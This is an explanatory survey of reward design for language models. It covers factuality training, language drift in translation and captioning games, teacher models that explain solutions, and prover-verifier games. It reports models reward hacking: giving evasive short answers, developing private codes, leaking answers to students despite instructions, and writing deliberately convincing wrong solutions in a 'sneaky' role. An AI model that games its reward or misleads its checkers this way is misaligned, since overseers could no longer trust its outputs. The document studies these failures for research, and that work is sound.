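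The researchers trained MiMo, a 7-billion-parameter model from Xiaomi, and tested it on questions about a supplied document. The share of answers with no unsupported claim rose from 35.0% to 79.4%, and the share of individual claims that were supported rose from 85.2% to 94.0%. But the average number of claims per answer fell from 14.2 to 5.4. By multiplication, the average answer went from 12.1 supported and 2.1 unsupported claims to 5.1 supported and 0.3 unsupported, so it lost about four supported claims for each unsupported one it avoided. Some of the lost claims may have been padding. The same entailment model supplied the training reward and judged the claims in this test. On a different set of questions, which Gemini 2.5 Pro checked by web search, the average answer lost between two and three supported claims for each unsupported one it avoided.

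Wang and colleagues describe overly brief and uninformative answers as reward hacking. Their reward already penalised answers that gave too little information, and they tried two further remedies. First, they had a judge model compare each answer with the original model's and rewarded the more informative one. This did not raise the number of claims much, perhaps because the original model's long answers contained so many errors that the judge kept choosing the short ones. Second, they rewarded the number of claims relative to the original model's answer. The answers got longer, but this variant was the least accurate on all three tests.

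A refusal is different from an evasive answer, but the two can be hard to tell apart from the scores. Wang and colleagues' trained version of Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, refused to answer about 30% of a set of questions about people. Refusing is right when a model doesn't know the answer. But the scoring counted any answer with no claims as fully correct, so refusals could account for more than half of the rise in accuracy from 5.0% to 44.2%.

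Wang and colleagues did not run the same training with a KL penalty, so its absence may or may not have caused the shorter answers. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a similar all-or-nothing reward, based on whether retrieved documents reveal any error in the answer, but uses a KL penalty to keep the model's general abilities from drifting.

### Paying for detail and relevance

Chen and colleagues tried to make short and evasive answers unprofitable by adding terms to the reward. If an answer contains T claims, of which F are supported, their formula is

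reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

The first term is precision, the second rewards detail and the third relevance. They added 1 to T to avoid dividing by zero, but this also discourages very short answers. An answer whose only claim is correct gets 0.5 for precision, while one with fifty claims, all correct, gets 0.98. This may partly explain why their model gave more supported facts after reinforcement learning on precision alone, when fine-tuning on the most precise of ten answers had reduced the number.

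The best preference rate, 54.4%, came without the detail term. Adding it with a weight of λ = 0.01 raised the number of supported facts per answer from 29.0 to 32.8 but lowered the preference rate to 51.8%. With λ = 0.1, the number of facts rose to 44.2, but GPT-4o preferred the answers only 45.7% of the time, even though the reward still included the relevance term. The detail term gives the same reward for any true fact, so the relevance term has to be strong enough to outweigh the gain from padding.

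Controlling length directly did not solve the problem either. Chen and colleagues also used direct preference optimization on pairs of answers that differed in precision but were within 10% of each other in length. Precision reached 67.8%, almost the same as with their best online reward, and the trained model's answers contained slightly more supported facts than the original model's. GPT-4o preferred them only 37.8% of the time, so answers can become less relevant even when length is controlled.

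Other rewards address different failures. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a general preference reward to keep answers readable and a length penalty to reduce redundancy, but the length penalty would not stop omission. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) adds the average factuality of a model's reasoning steps to a reward for a correct final answer. A model that avoids the question loses the reward for the final answer, but this works only for questions whose answers a program can check.

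For summaries, the most direct remedy is to reward recall as well as precision. *SUMONE* (2026) does this for a summariser that condenses an AI agent's history. A model tries to reconstruct hidden parts of the history from the summary, and a judge scores both how much of the reconstruction is correct and how much of the original it recovers. Omissions therefore lower the reward. The summariser could avoid them by keeping nearly everything, so the reward also penalises length.

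### When usefulness invites invention

Unlike a reward for support, which encourages a summariser to leave things out, a reward for usefulness can encourage it to make things up. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026) describes a content moderation system in which one model summarises a post and another decides from the summary whether the post breaks a rule. The summariser is rewarded when the verdict is correct, so it could gain by inventing a detail that makes a true violation obvious. The paper describes an optional faithfulness reward to prevent this, but gives it a weight of zero because the KL penalty was enough to keep the summaries faithful and fluent in its experiments. On XSum, RLEF's KL penalty instead preserved the baseline's inventions, so the penalty can protect faithfulness only if the baseline is already faithful.

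*MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general argument for why usefulness alone isn't enough. Its summariser keeps running notes on a conversation or document, within a fixed token limit, for another model to use later. The main reward depends on how much the notes help a third model, the critic, predict what will matter for the task, such as the answer to a later question. Many different notes can support the same prediction, and the reward doesn't penalise those that contain plausible text that never appeared in the source.

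Jeong and colleagues therefore add a second reward for how closely the new notes depend on the previous notes and the latest piece of text. Adding random content or making the notes generic weakens that dependence. The researchers report that their method gives better factual grounding than the methods they compared it to. The notes still can't recover what an earlier version left out unless the conversation or document returns to it.

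## Speakers and listeners trained together in translation and image games

ANTOR's language understanding module, QANet and the entailment model that scored BBC summaries all stayed fixed while the generator trained against them. If the model that interprets the generator's messages is trained too, both can drift away from ordinary English, because a strange message still succeeds once that model has learned what it means. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) designed a translation game to measure how far the models drift.

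### Scoring only the German

In the game, one model translates a French sentence into English, and another translates that English into German. The French–English model is the generator and the English–German model is the reader. The generator's reward is

log p(German reference | English message)

where the reader supplies the probability. Reinforcement learning trains the generator to raise this reward. Ordinary supervised learning trains the reader to produce the German reference from whatever English it receives.

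Neither kind of training checks the English, but Lee and colleagues could compare each English message with a human translation because the sentences are captions from Multi30k, a collection of about 30,000 images with captions in all three languages. A rising German BLEU score means the models are communicating better, and a falling English score means their English is drifting. Most dialogue tasks don't allow this comparison, because nobody can say exactly what the sentence at each turn should have been.

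Both models had learned translation from TED talks, so image captions were new to them. The researchers limited each English message to the length of the French sentence. Without the limit, the generator was not rewarded for stopping and kept repeating the same token. The extra length alone would have lowered the English score.

| What trained, and on what | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
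| Neither model (before the game) | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Reader only | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both, reward only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both, plus images | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Both, plus a language model of Wikipedia | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Both, plus a language model of Wikipedia and images | 23.7 | 27.9 |
| Both, plus a language model of captions | 25.1 | 27.7 |
| Both, plus a language model of captions and images | 26.2 | 27.9 |

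With the reward alone, the German score rose by 8.2 points and the English score fell by 14.8. Training only the reader raised the German score by 6.1 points and left the English unchanged, so most of the German gain didn't depend on the drift. Letting the generator change added the other 2.1 points.

One caption described an old man in a black jacket looking at a table. The generator wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table table table table table table". The reader translated this into a German sentence about an older man in a black shirt looking at the table, which is nearly right, though the English never mentions a man. In another run, the generator wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 test captions where the human translation had "child". Nothing in the training data linked the two words, so the models must have developed this private meaning during the game.

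### Fluent English with the wrong meaning

Lee and colleagues then added a reward for fluency, equal to a weight times the log probability of the message under a separate English language model. This restored much of the English score. However, the language model received only the English, so the fluency reward didn't measure whether the message matched the French. In the paper's example, a generator that has to convey "2 elephants and 1 lion" could send "democracy is a political system", which is fluent English, as long as the reader had learned to translate it as 2 elephants and 1 lion.

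The researchers checked what the fluency reward had restored by counting, for each part of speech, how often the generator used the same word as the human translation.

| Reward | "to" | Determiners | Nouns | Verbs | Adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German only | 22% | 57% | 38% | 17% | 32% |
| Plus language model | 55% | 72% | 39% | 18% | 21% |
| Plus language model and images | 62% | 74% | 43% | 26% | 33% |

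Rewarding fluency with the language model brought back words like "to" and "the", but results for nouns and verbs hardly changed and those for adjectives got worse. The paper's central finding is that this reward restored much of the grammar but little of the link between words and meanings. The counts probably exaggerate the loss of meaning, because a good synonym counts as a miss. The generator also put unnecessary quotation marks into captions, a pattern that came from the language model's training text.

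To restore the meanings, Lee and colleagues used a separate model, trained to match pictures with human-written captions, to score how well the English message fitted the picture that the French caption described. This model stays frozen, so it can't learn that "punk" means a child. With the images and the language model together, they no longer saw swaps of that kind.

The images alone barely improved the English BLEU score. Combined with a language model, they added 1 to 2 points, less than the 3.4 points gained by training the language model on captions instead of Wikipedia. Each set-up had only three runs, and scores varied by a point or two between them. The word counts are better evidence than BLEU that the images helped, because nouns, verbs and adjectives all improved, but the study did not have people read the messages.

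All of these restraints also improved the German translations. The drift did not help with the task here, unlike in the restaurant example, where a penalty always makes the reader somewhat less successful. Lee and colleagues suggest that the restraints give the two models a smaller, more stable set of messages to learn.

The fluency reward resembles a KL penalty, but it doesn't take the French sentence into account, which matters for preserving meaning. A KL penalty against the supervised baseline compares the probabilities that the trained model and the baseline assign to a message given the French sentence. A baseline that has learned to translate "enfant" would assign "punk" a very low probability as its translation, so the penalty for using it would be high. Lee and colleagues didn't test such a penalty.

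### Learning from a copy

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, used the same game to test a method that needs neither images nor a separate language model. They adapted it from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the one before. The method keeps a "student" generator and reader, and repeats these steps:

1. Copy the student generator and reader to make a "teacher" pair.
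2. Train the teacher pair together on the game for 4,000 steps, with only the German score as the goal.
3. Have the teacher generator translate a set of French sentences, and train the student generator to reproduce its English for 200 steps.
4. Freeze the student generator and train the student reader on its English for 300 steps.
5. Discard the teachers and start again from the updated student.

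The student generator never trains on the German score. It only briefly imitates a teacher model that has. In theory, 200 steps are enough to pick up patterns that recur in many sentences, but not enough to memorise the teacher's oddities. Two results support this. In most rounds, an independent language model assigned the student's English a higher probability than the teacher's. When Lu and colleagues switched to ordinary joint training partway through, the English score soon dropped sharply.

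They compared the method with mixing a supervised loss on the TED talk translations into the training, as in the combined objective described earlier. (Their generators learned from gradients passed back through the reader, not from reinforcement learning, so the scores aren't directly comparable with those of Lee and colleagues.)

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU | Correct image identified |
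|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.4 | 15.7 | 21.9% |
| Reader only | 29.4 | 22.0 | 21.9% |
| Both, German score only | 14.5 | 27.1 | 9.7% |
| Both, plus supervised loss (weight 0.1) | 19.2 | 27.4 | 13.6% |
| Both, plus supervised loss (weight 1) | 29.7 | 27.4 | 23.7% |
| Both, plus supervised loss (weight 5) | 30.8 | 24.6 | 23.5% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 29.4 | 28.3 | 21.7% |

The last column measures meaning by how often a separate model chose the right picture out of 20 from the English message. Guessing would give 5%. Seeded iterated learning got the best German score and kept both measures of the English where they started. A supervised loss with a weight of 1 came close, with slightly better English and slightly worse German.

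Twenty-two people also compared pairs of English translations. When they could see the French, they preferred translations from seeded iterated learning to those from the untrained starting model 60% of the time, and to those from training on the German score alone 88% of the time. When they saw only the English, they preferred the starting model's translations 59% of the time. Seeded iterated learning may have made the translations more accurate and slightly less natural, but there were too few comparisons to distinguish it from the starting model. People preferred human-written captions to those from seeded iterated learning more than three-quarters of the time.

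A steady average score can also hide failures in individual captions. For a man in a harness climbing a rock wall, the trained generator wrote "a man that the datawall of the datad". In other captions, it wrote "data" or "datad" where the human version had "skiers" and "lodge". The starting model had translated these captions badly too, so seeded iterated learning may have replaced one error with another instead of damaging good English. Still, after training, the generator seems to use "data" and "datad" as filler for rare words.

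Lu and colleagues also tried a KL penalty and found it worse than no restraint at all, for both English and German. They blame part of the penalty's formula. If π is the generator and ρ the reference model, then

KL(π‖ρ) = −H(π) − E[log ρ(y)]

where H is the entropy, which measures how varied the generator's output is. Lowering the KL therefore means making the output more varied as well as more probable under ρ, and they think the extra variety made the drift worse. When they dropped the entropy term and kept the other, the results were better than with no restraint, but the English still drifted more than under seeded iterated learning.

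This is weak evidence against KL penalties in general. Their reference was a language model trained on English captions, and like Lee and colleagues' language models, it never received the French sentence. The penalty therefore pulled the generator towards any plausible caption, whereas a penalty against the supervised translator would have pulled it towards plausible translations of that sentence.

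### Adding the human examples back

After the initial training, seeded iterated learning uses no human-written English. Each student learns from a teacher that began as a copy of the previous student, so small changes could add up over the rounds. The same thing happens when an engineer measures each round's KL from the last round's model. A follow-up paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), found some evidence of this. Models trained with seeded iterated learning gave human translations a much lower probability than models trained with the supervised loss did, although their own English still scored well.

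The supervised loss had a different problem. The English score repeatedly collapsed after about 150,000 steps. The earlier comparison used each run at its best German score, so it would not have shown a collapse late in training. Raising the supervised loss's weight mostly delayed the collapse, and too high a weight significantly lowered the German score.

Lu and colleagues compared the directions in which the German score and the supervised loss pushed the generator's parameters. The two directions were unrelated early in training but began to oppose each other when the English collapsed. The supervised examples came from talks and the game used captions, so the generator may have been unable to improve on both. The researchers acknowledge they don't know exactly how this conflict would cause drift.

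Their solution was to add the supervised loss only when training the teacher:

teacher's loss = loss on the German + α × supervised loss

with α = 0.5. The student still just imitates the teacher, so it never has to follow two conflicting objectives. The paper plots the results over five runs without listing final scores. In the plots, the German score is similar to that of the other two methods, the English score ends higher than either, and there is no late collapse. Human translations become more probable than under the original method, though not as probable as with the supervised loss alone. Mixing human examples into the student's lessons instead was less reliable, and the best mixture still did worse.

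### Three ways for a description to drift

BLEU combines grammar and meaning in one number. Lazaridou and colleagues separated the two in their image game, where the speaker is the generator and the listener is the reader. The pictures are cartoon scenes of two children, Jenny and Mike. The speaker's reward is 1 if the listener chooses the right picture and −1 if not.

*Structural drift* is a loss of grammar or fluency. After reward training without a restraint, a speaker described a camping scene as "it is camping camping", followed by many more repetitions. The researchers measured this kind of drift by the description's log probability under a language model that doesn't receive the picture.

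*Semantic drift* is the loss of the link between the words and the picture. For example, another speaker wrote "the tent is in the tree" about a tent on the ground. The sentence is grammatical, but the speaker had come to use "tree" to mean the ground. The researchers measured this drift with a model that receives the picture.

*Pragmatic drift* occurs when a person interprets a description differently from the way the speaker's training assumes, as with "Mike has a hat" when Mike has a hat in both pictures. Neither log probability would reveal the problem, since the sentence is fluent and true. Lazaridou and colleagues estimated this drift by measuring how much better the listener trained with the speaker did than human listeners.

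### Changing the captioner or choosing among its captions

Lazaridou and colleagues began with a model trained to write ordinary captions and compared three ways to adapt it to the game. Fine-tuning changed the captioner's weights to raise the reward, with or without a KL penalty. Joint training combined the reward with a supervised loss on human captions. Reranking left the captioner unchanged and used the reward to train a small scoring model to choose which of the captioner's 20 captions to send.

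They tested two scoring models. The "product of experts" model merged the two pictures into a single representation and scored how well each caption matched it. The "noisy channel" model compared the caption with each picture separately and estimated which picture a listener would choose. In the table, log probabilities closer to zero mean less drift, and the success rates are for pairs of similar pictures.

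| Speaker | Success with its own listener | Success with people | Log probability without picture | Log probability with picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioner, no reward | 77% | 78% | −8.6 | −7.7 |
| Fine-tuning, no KL penalty | 82% | 62% | −442 | −280 |
| Fine-tuning, KL penalty | 79% | 69% | −11.8 | −10.8 |
| Reward plus supervised loss (weight 1) | 90% | 69% | −10.7 | −10.6 |
| Reranking, product of experts | 92% | 81% | −10.2 | −8.8 |
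| Reranking, noisy channel | 83% | 86% | −10.0 | −8.6 |

The KL penalty prevented nearly all the damage that fine-tuning did to the grammar, but people chose the right picture less often from the resulting descriptions (69%) than from the original captioner's (78%). Joint training with the supervised loss also kept the language recognisable. It had the same result with people, even though the speaker's success with its own listener rose to 90%.

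Noisy-channel reranking was the only method in the table that clearly improved on the captioner for human listeners. It chooses among the captioner's own captions, which limits how far the language can drift. Comparing the caption with each picture separately probably also helped, because it favours captions that fit the target better than the alternative.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to fine-tuning. The rerankers received both pictures, but the fine-tuned speaker received only the target, so it had little chance of mentioning how the two differed. People also judged the fine-tuned speakers and the rerankers in separate sessions. Neither of these explains why a fine-tuned speaker did better with its own listener than the plain captioner did, but worse with people.

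Ranking the speakers by drift would not have identified the best one. Another version of the product of experts, which gave more weight to the captioner's own preferences, drifted less than the noisy channel on both measures, but people succeeded with it only 78% of the time. Reranking also works only if at least one of the 20 captions is useful. Lazaridou and colleagues expect it to work poorly with a general language model, whose samples might not fit the situation at all.

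### Why a listener that learns allows private meanings

"Mike has a hat" came from an experiment in which the speaker chose among human-written captions of the target picture, so structural and semantic drift were impossible. When Lazaridou and colleagues trained only the listener and the speaker's scoring model, the listener succeeded 88% of the time and people 92%. When they also trained both models' image-processing networks, the listener's success rose to 96% and people's fell slightly, to 88%, even though the captions were still good English.

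A chance imbalance can start this. Suppose the speaker sometimes sends "Mike has a hat" when the words fit both pictures, and the target happens to be the darker picture in 55% of those cases. Training then makes the listener assign the darker picture a slightly higher probability given that phrase. Since the listener chooses the more probable picture, it now chooses the darker one every time. The speaker gets a reward of 1 for using the phrase when the target is darker and −1 when it is lighter, so it soon uses the phrase only for darker targets. This gives the listener even clearer examples to learn from, and the two models end up using "Mike has a hat" to mean "the darker picture".

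A frozen listener can't learn the imbalance, so this process can't start. But the listener may already have a bias, such as choosing the darker picture whenever the words fit both, and the speaker can learn to exploit it.

Lazaridou and colleagues retrained four of the speakers with a frozen listener that had learned from human captions chosen to distinguish the two pictures. People's success rate rose from 69% to 75% with the KL-penalised speaker and from 81% to 86% with the product of experts. It hardly changed with the noisy channel, and fell from 71% to 68% with a speaker that had a weak supervised loss.

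The researchers had also used this frozen listener as an independent check on speakers trained with other listeners. In those tests, its success rate with the same four speakers averaged only 1.5 points higher than people's. When it supplied the reward, the average gap grew to 6.5 points, and the gap for the speaker with the weak supervised loss reached 12. Although the listener hadn't changed, its score had become a worse guide to what people would understand.

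The two listeners in *Know your audience* were also frozen. In the experiment described earlier, where the second listener received only the top-right corner of each image, the speaker's mentions of objects in the bottom-left corner rose from 29% of captions to 60%, and mentions of objects in the top-right fell from 31% to about 14%. When one listener received only greyscale images, "the yellow jacket with a black hood" became "yellow". The words kept their ordinary meanings in both cases, but the shorter caption no longer identifies what is pictured. The reward caused that loss because it favoured any information that only one listener could use. On ordinary photographs, even the listener that received colour images did far worse at the end of training than at the start.

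Limits on the speaker's training, as well as the frozen listeners, reduced the drift in its language. The language model inside the speaker was frozen, and less than 0.1% of the speaker's parameters could change. When the researchers let more of the speaker train, its language drifted more, even though the listeners were still frozen.

Freezing the listener didn't prevent exploitation either. In one variant, the reward was the difference between the two listeners' match scores for the target, so the speaker didn't have to distinguish the target from other pictures. With the grey-scale listener, the speaker named the same colour for every image, which still scored better than an ordinary caption. In the main experiments, one run on photographs produced long, repetitive captions. An independent language model assigned these a higher probability per token than normal captions, much as Hosking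 and Riedel's fluency reward favoured a looping question. The experiments included no human listeners, so they can't show whether people would have understood the captions as the model listeners did.

### Frozen readers and shared models since 2025

These games used small models, but *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reports that drift also occurs in current language models, including in the reasoning text they write before an answer. Recent image captioning systems mostly avoid training the reader with the generator. *CapRL* (2025) gives a caption to a separate language model that can't process images and has it answer multiple-choice questions about the picture. The captioner's reward is the share of correct answers. The researchers kept only questions that can't be answered without the image, so the reader can't succeed through general knowledge.

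*CapRL++* (2026) extends this to video. It argues that models trained to judge quality are open to reward hacking, for example when they prefer long captions, and presents answer accuracy as an objective alternative. Accuracy does remove the judge's preferences from the reward. But Lazaridou and colleagues' listener also had an objectively right answer, and speakers still learned descriptions that worked better for it than for people. A false detail also does not lower the reward if no question depends on it. *SafeCap* (2026) similarly uses a frozen text-only reader, together with a judge that scores from 0 to 5 how well a response meets the legitimate needs behind the question.

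In *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one language model translates a sentence into another language and then back again. The reward is the overlap between the result and the original. The generator and the reader are the same model, so any change to one changes the other. With this reward alone, a model could get the maximum reward by leaving the sentence untranslated, since copying it twice reproduces it exactly.

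*Mending the Holes* (2026) describes checks that would catch this. It trains translators with a model that estimates translation quality, and also tests whether the output is in the right language and whether its words correspond to those in the source. Like the images in the original translation game, the word test ties the message to its meaning independently of the main reward.

Other researchers have tried to make the listener more like the people it stands in for. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) trains a listener to predict where people look as they search a scene for a described object. The speaker's reward comes from these predicted eye movements, which can show what words helped the search. The paper cites evidence that current models' descriptions differ greatly from human ones, with unnecessary detail that often fails to single out the object. The listener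 is still a model of people's behaviour, so the speaker could in principle learn to exploit its mistakes too.

*Tandem Training for Language Models* (2025) makes the reward depend on whether a partner model can take over the text and continue it. A generator that used a private code would then usually lose its reward, unless the partner had learned the code. The researchers tested this only on one set of school mathematics problems and left other kinds of text to future work.

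People also develop private meanings, such as a short nickname for a picture they have discussed several times. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) trains speakers to do this in simulated games with recurring images. The reward rises when the listener succeeds and falls as the message gets longer, so a shorter description increases the reward only if the listener still understands it. Unlike the pact over "Mike has a hat", these conventions form within a single game, and the listener has the full record of earlier descriptions and guesses. A person who joins from the start has the same record, and human listeners could follow the shortened descriptions.

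## Explanations rewarded by how well a weaker model can use them

When a listener picks the right picture, the description has given it what the game required. But a student that gives the right answer after reading an explanation may have learned nothing, because the explanation may have contained the answer. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) faced this problem in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, where they trained one model to explain solutions to another. They addressed it with a KL penalty that uses the student as its reference instead of the supervised baseline.

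### A teacher that already has the solution

Engineers often train small reasoning models by *distillation*, fine-tuning them on a teacher model's written reasoning. The teacher has usually learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. A small model trained directly with that reward learns nothing from problems it never solves, and the reward doesn't measure how instructive the teacher's reasoning is.

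Cetin and colleagues gave their generator, the teacher, both the question and the solution, so it only had to write an explanation that led from one to the other. The reader was a student model that received the question and the explanation. Both models had 7 billion parameters and came from Alibaba's Qwen family, so the student was weaker mainly because it lacked the solution.

The first part of the reward measures how probable the solution becomes to the student:

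solution reward = average log p(solution token | question, explanation, earlier solution tokens)

Suppose three pens cost £2 and the question is what 12 pens cost. One explanation reads "Twelve pens make four groups of three, and each group costs £2, so the total is 4 × 2 = 8". Another reads "The answer is 8". If the student gives the solution a probability of 0.95 after the first and 0.99 after the second, the solution rewards are −0.05 and −0.01. The bare answer earns the higher reward without any mistake by the student, though it would not help anyone work out the price of 15 pens.

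The second part penalises the teacher for writing things that the student could not have expected:

reader penalty = average KL(teacher's next-token probabilities ‖ student's next-token probabilities)

The average is over the explanation's tokens. At each token, both models have the question and the explanation so far, but only the teacher has the solution. The full reward is the solution reward minus three times the reader penalty.

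After "The answer is", the teacher puts nearly all its probability on "8". If the student gives "8" a probability of 0.2, the divergence at that token is log(1/0.2), or 1.6 nats. Averaged over four tokens, that is 0.4, and the bare answer's reward falls to about −1.2. In the longer explanation, "8" follows "4 × 2 =", so the student also gives it a high probability. The largest divergence might be 0.5 nats, at the word "four", but averaged over about 20 tokens the penalty is small, and the reward is about −0.13.

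The usual KL penalty would probably not have had this effect. It compares the teacher with an earlier version of itself that also has the solution in its prompt, and language models readily repeat text from their prompts. The student doesn't see the solution and can't predict it, so the reader penalty is high wherever the teacher uses the solution without leading up to it. Lu and colleagues' penalty in the translation game also used a reference that lacked part of the input, but the missing part was the French sentence, which was the message itself. Here the missing part is the solution, which the explanation is supposed to make predictable.

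### Removing the reader penalty

Cetin and colleagues tested the teachers by having each one write explanations for about 17,000 mathematics and coding problems. They fine-tuned new students on these explanations and gave the students three tests of mathematics and science. They then compared the results with those of students trained on edited reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters.

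| Source of the explanations | AIME 2024 | MATH 500 | GPQA Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original 7B student) | 10.0% | 74.2% | 33.3% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, edited | 20.0% | 82.0% | 37.8% | 46.6% |
| Teacher, full reward | 23.3% | 82.8% | 42.4% | 49.5% |
| Teacher, no reader penalty | 6.7% | 63.8% | 31.8% | 34.1% |
| Teacher, averages only | 23.3% | 79.0% | 40.0% | 47.4% |

Without the reader penalty, the teacher learned to repeat the solution instead of explaining it. Students fine-tuned on these copies did worse than the model they started from. The ordinary KL penalty, with β = 0.04, didn't prevent the copying, though a stronger one might have. Cetin and colleagues also moved the penalty's reference model towards the current teacher every 32 steps, which weakens the restraint. Measuring each round's KL from the previous round's model weakens it in the same way.

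The last row of the table concerns two terms that the full reward includes alongside the two averages: the student's lowest log probability for any solution token and the highest divergence at any explanation token, each with a weight of 0.01. In an explanation of 10,000 tokens, each token contributes only a ten-thousandth of the average, so the teacher could hide an unexplained leap by padding the text around it. The extra term gives the worst token an additional weight of one hundredth, which is 100 times as much. Without these terms, the explanations grew to almost twice the length of R1's and filled up with restatements, but the students' scores fell by only about two points, so the terms matter much less than the penalty itself.

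The gain over R1 is less certain than the failure without the penalty. AIME has 30 problems and each student got one attempt per problem, so the difference between 20.0% and 23.3% is a single problem. The teacher's explanations also gave a 32-billion-parameter student a higher average than R1's did (73.2% versus 71.5%), but R1's worked slightly better for the small student on a coding test. The teacher wasn't independent of R1, because it had brief supervised training on R1's edited reasoning, and the student that supplied the reward had learned from the same material.

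These tests are still a fairly good independent check, because the students had to solve new problems without an explanation. A teacher that had only learned to raise the solution's probability would have failed, as the copying teacher did. But no people tried to learn from the explanations, and nobody systematically checked the steps. This reward barely penalizes a false step if the student assigns high probability to both the step and the solution.

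Cetin and colleagues also examined the reward before using it for reinforcement learning. Their teacher wrote 16 explanations of each problem, which they ranked by reward. They then trained one student on all the top-ranked explanations, another on all those ranked second, and so on. Rank correlated with student performance at above 0.89. The top-ranked explanations alone gave 90% of the improvement that R1's reasoning gave, so choosing among the teacher's explanations achieved much of the benefit without reinforcement learning. As with the question writers, though, this correlation comes from text that the teacher wrote before that training.

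### Why the two parts belong together

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, derived almost the same reward from a different starting point. Write x for the question, z for an explanation, and π for a student that writes its own explanation before answering. Its chance of being correct is a sum over every explanation it might write:

P(correct | x) = Σ π(z | x) π(correct | x, z)

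Now let q be a model that has a correct answer and writes explanations too. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(z) turns the sum into an average over q's explanations. The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so

log P(correct | x) ≥ E[log π(correct | x, z)] − KL(q(z) ‖ π(z | x))

The right-hand side is the solution reward minus the reader penalty, with a weight of 1 and sums in place of averages. An increase in the solution's probability therefore counts towards the student's own chance of success only after we subtract how unlikely the student was to think of the explanation. The two sides are equal when q generates each explanation as often as the student does in the cases where it goes on to answer correctly. This is the same Bayesian update as in Korbak and colleagues, with the reader as the prior.

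Cetin and colleagues average over tokens instead of summing, which changes the balance. If the solution has 200 tokens and the explanation has 4,000, their weight of 3 is equivalent to a weight of only 3 × 200 / 4,000 = 0.15 on sums. A longer explanation lowers this weight further, which is consistent with the padding they saw when they removed the extremes. Zhou and colleagues also average over tokens, accepting some bias in return for less noise.

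Their training allows little copying, because the model with the answer mostly imitates text from a model that didn't have it. The question-only model writes explanations, and the model with the answer learns to imitate them, giving more weight to those that more often led to correct answers. The model with the answer then writes explanations for the question-only model to learn from. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) also uses a copy of the student that has the solution. Its method moves the student towards that copy only at tokens that raise the student's expected reward, and away from the copy at tokens that lower that reward.

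### Tutors that give the answer away

Conversational tutors can exploit a reward for student success in the same way. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter tutor whose reward combined the student's success with a penalty for poor teaching. Without the penalty, student success was highest, but the tutor leaked answers. Sometimes it left the student only a trivial step such as "2+3=?", although its instructions forbade this. Raising the penalty reduced both leaks and student success, presumably in part because some of that success had come from copying.

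*The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) instead makes honest teaching a condition of the reward. A judge model reads the conversation, and the tutor gets a fixed penalty if it stated anything false, confirmed a student's error or handed over the solution. Otherwise, the reward depends on the fraction of the possible improvement the student made, which is half for a student who goes from 40% to 70%. The judge checks for false statements, which Cetin and colleagues' reward does not, but the tutor may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

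### Solutions that a small model can check

People often need to know whether a model's solution is right, which is different from learning how to solve the problem. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, call a solution *legible* if a reader can understand it well enough to spot any errors. They trained a large model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, the prover, to write solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. A much smaller model, the verifier, read each solution and estimated whether it was correct.

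In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI first trained a prover, for comparison, with a reward only for correct final answers. Its solutions became longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and later they became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. People given 45 seconds per solution got worse at judging them, making nearly twice as many errors as on less optimised solutions. The training included a small KL penalty towards the starting model, but this didn't keep the solutions readable.

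The prover–verifier training went in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the starting prover and from every earlier round.
2. The prover trains against this verifier. Its prompt assigns it one of two roles. In the "helpful" role, the reward favours correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and in the "sneaky" role it favours convincing solutions that are wrong.
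3. Both models return to their starting weights for the next round, and the new solutions join the verifier's training examples.

One sneaky solution from a late round concerns two flatmates who need to paint 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet per gallon. It lays out every step neatly but gives 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three. Training the verifier on errors like this makes the same trick less effective. The sneaky role also creates an incentive for the helpful prover to show its steps, because a wrong answer is as easy to state as a right one, and a verifier too small to solve the problem has no basis for trusting an answer alone.

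The reward puts being convincing ahead of being correct. It is based on the difference between a solution's verifier score and the average score for solutions to the same problem. In the helpful role, any solution below the average gets −1. Otherwise, a correct solution earns the difference and a wrong one loses it. If four solutions score 2, 1, 0 and −1 and only the second is wrong, their rewards are 1.5, −0.5, −1 and −1, so the two correct solutions below the average get less than the wrong one.

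Kirchner and colleagues also tried putting correctness first, but training went worse. The helpful and sneaky solutions developed different styles, and the researchers suspect that the verifier learned to recognise the styles instead of finding errors.

### What people could check, and what it cost

In the main human test, 75 people made 15,983 judgements, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each model. They judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, they judged them about as accurately as solutions from the starting model, which had been lightly trained on human-written mathematics. The method therefore maintained legibility, but didn't improve it, as the model became more accurate.

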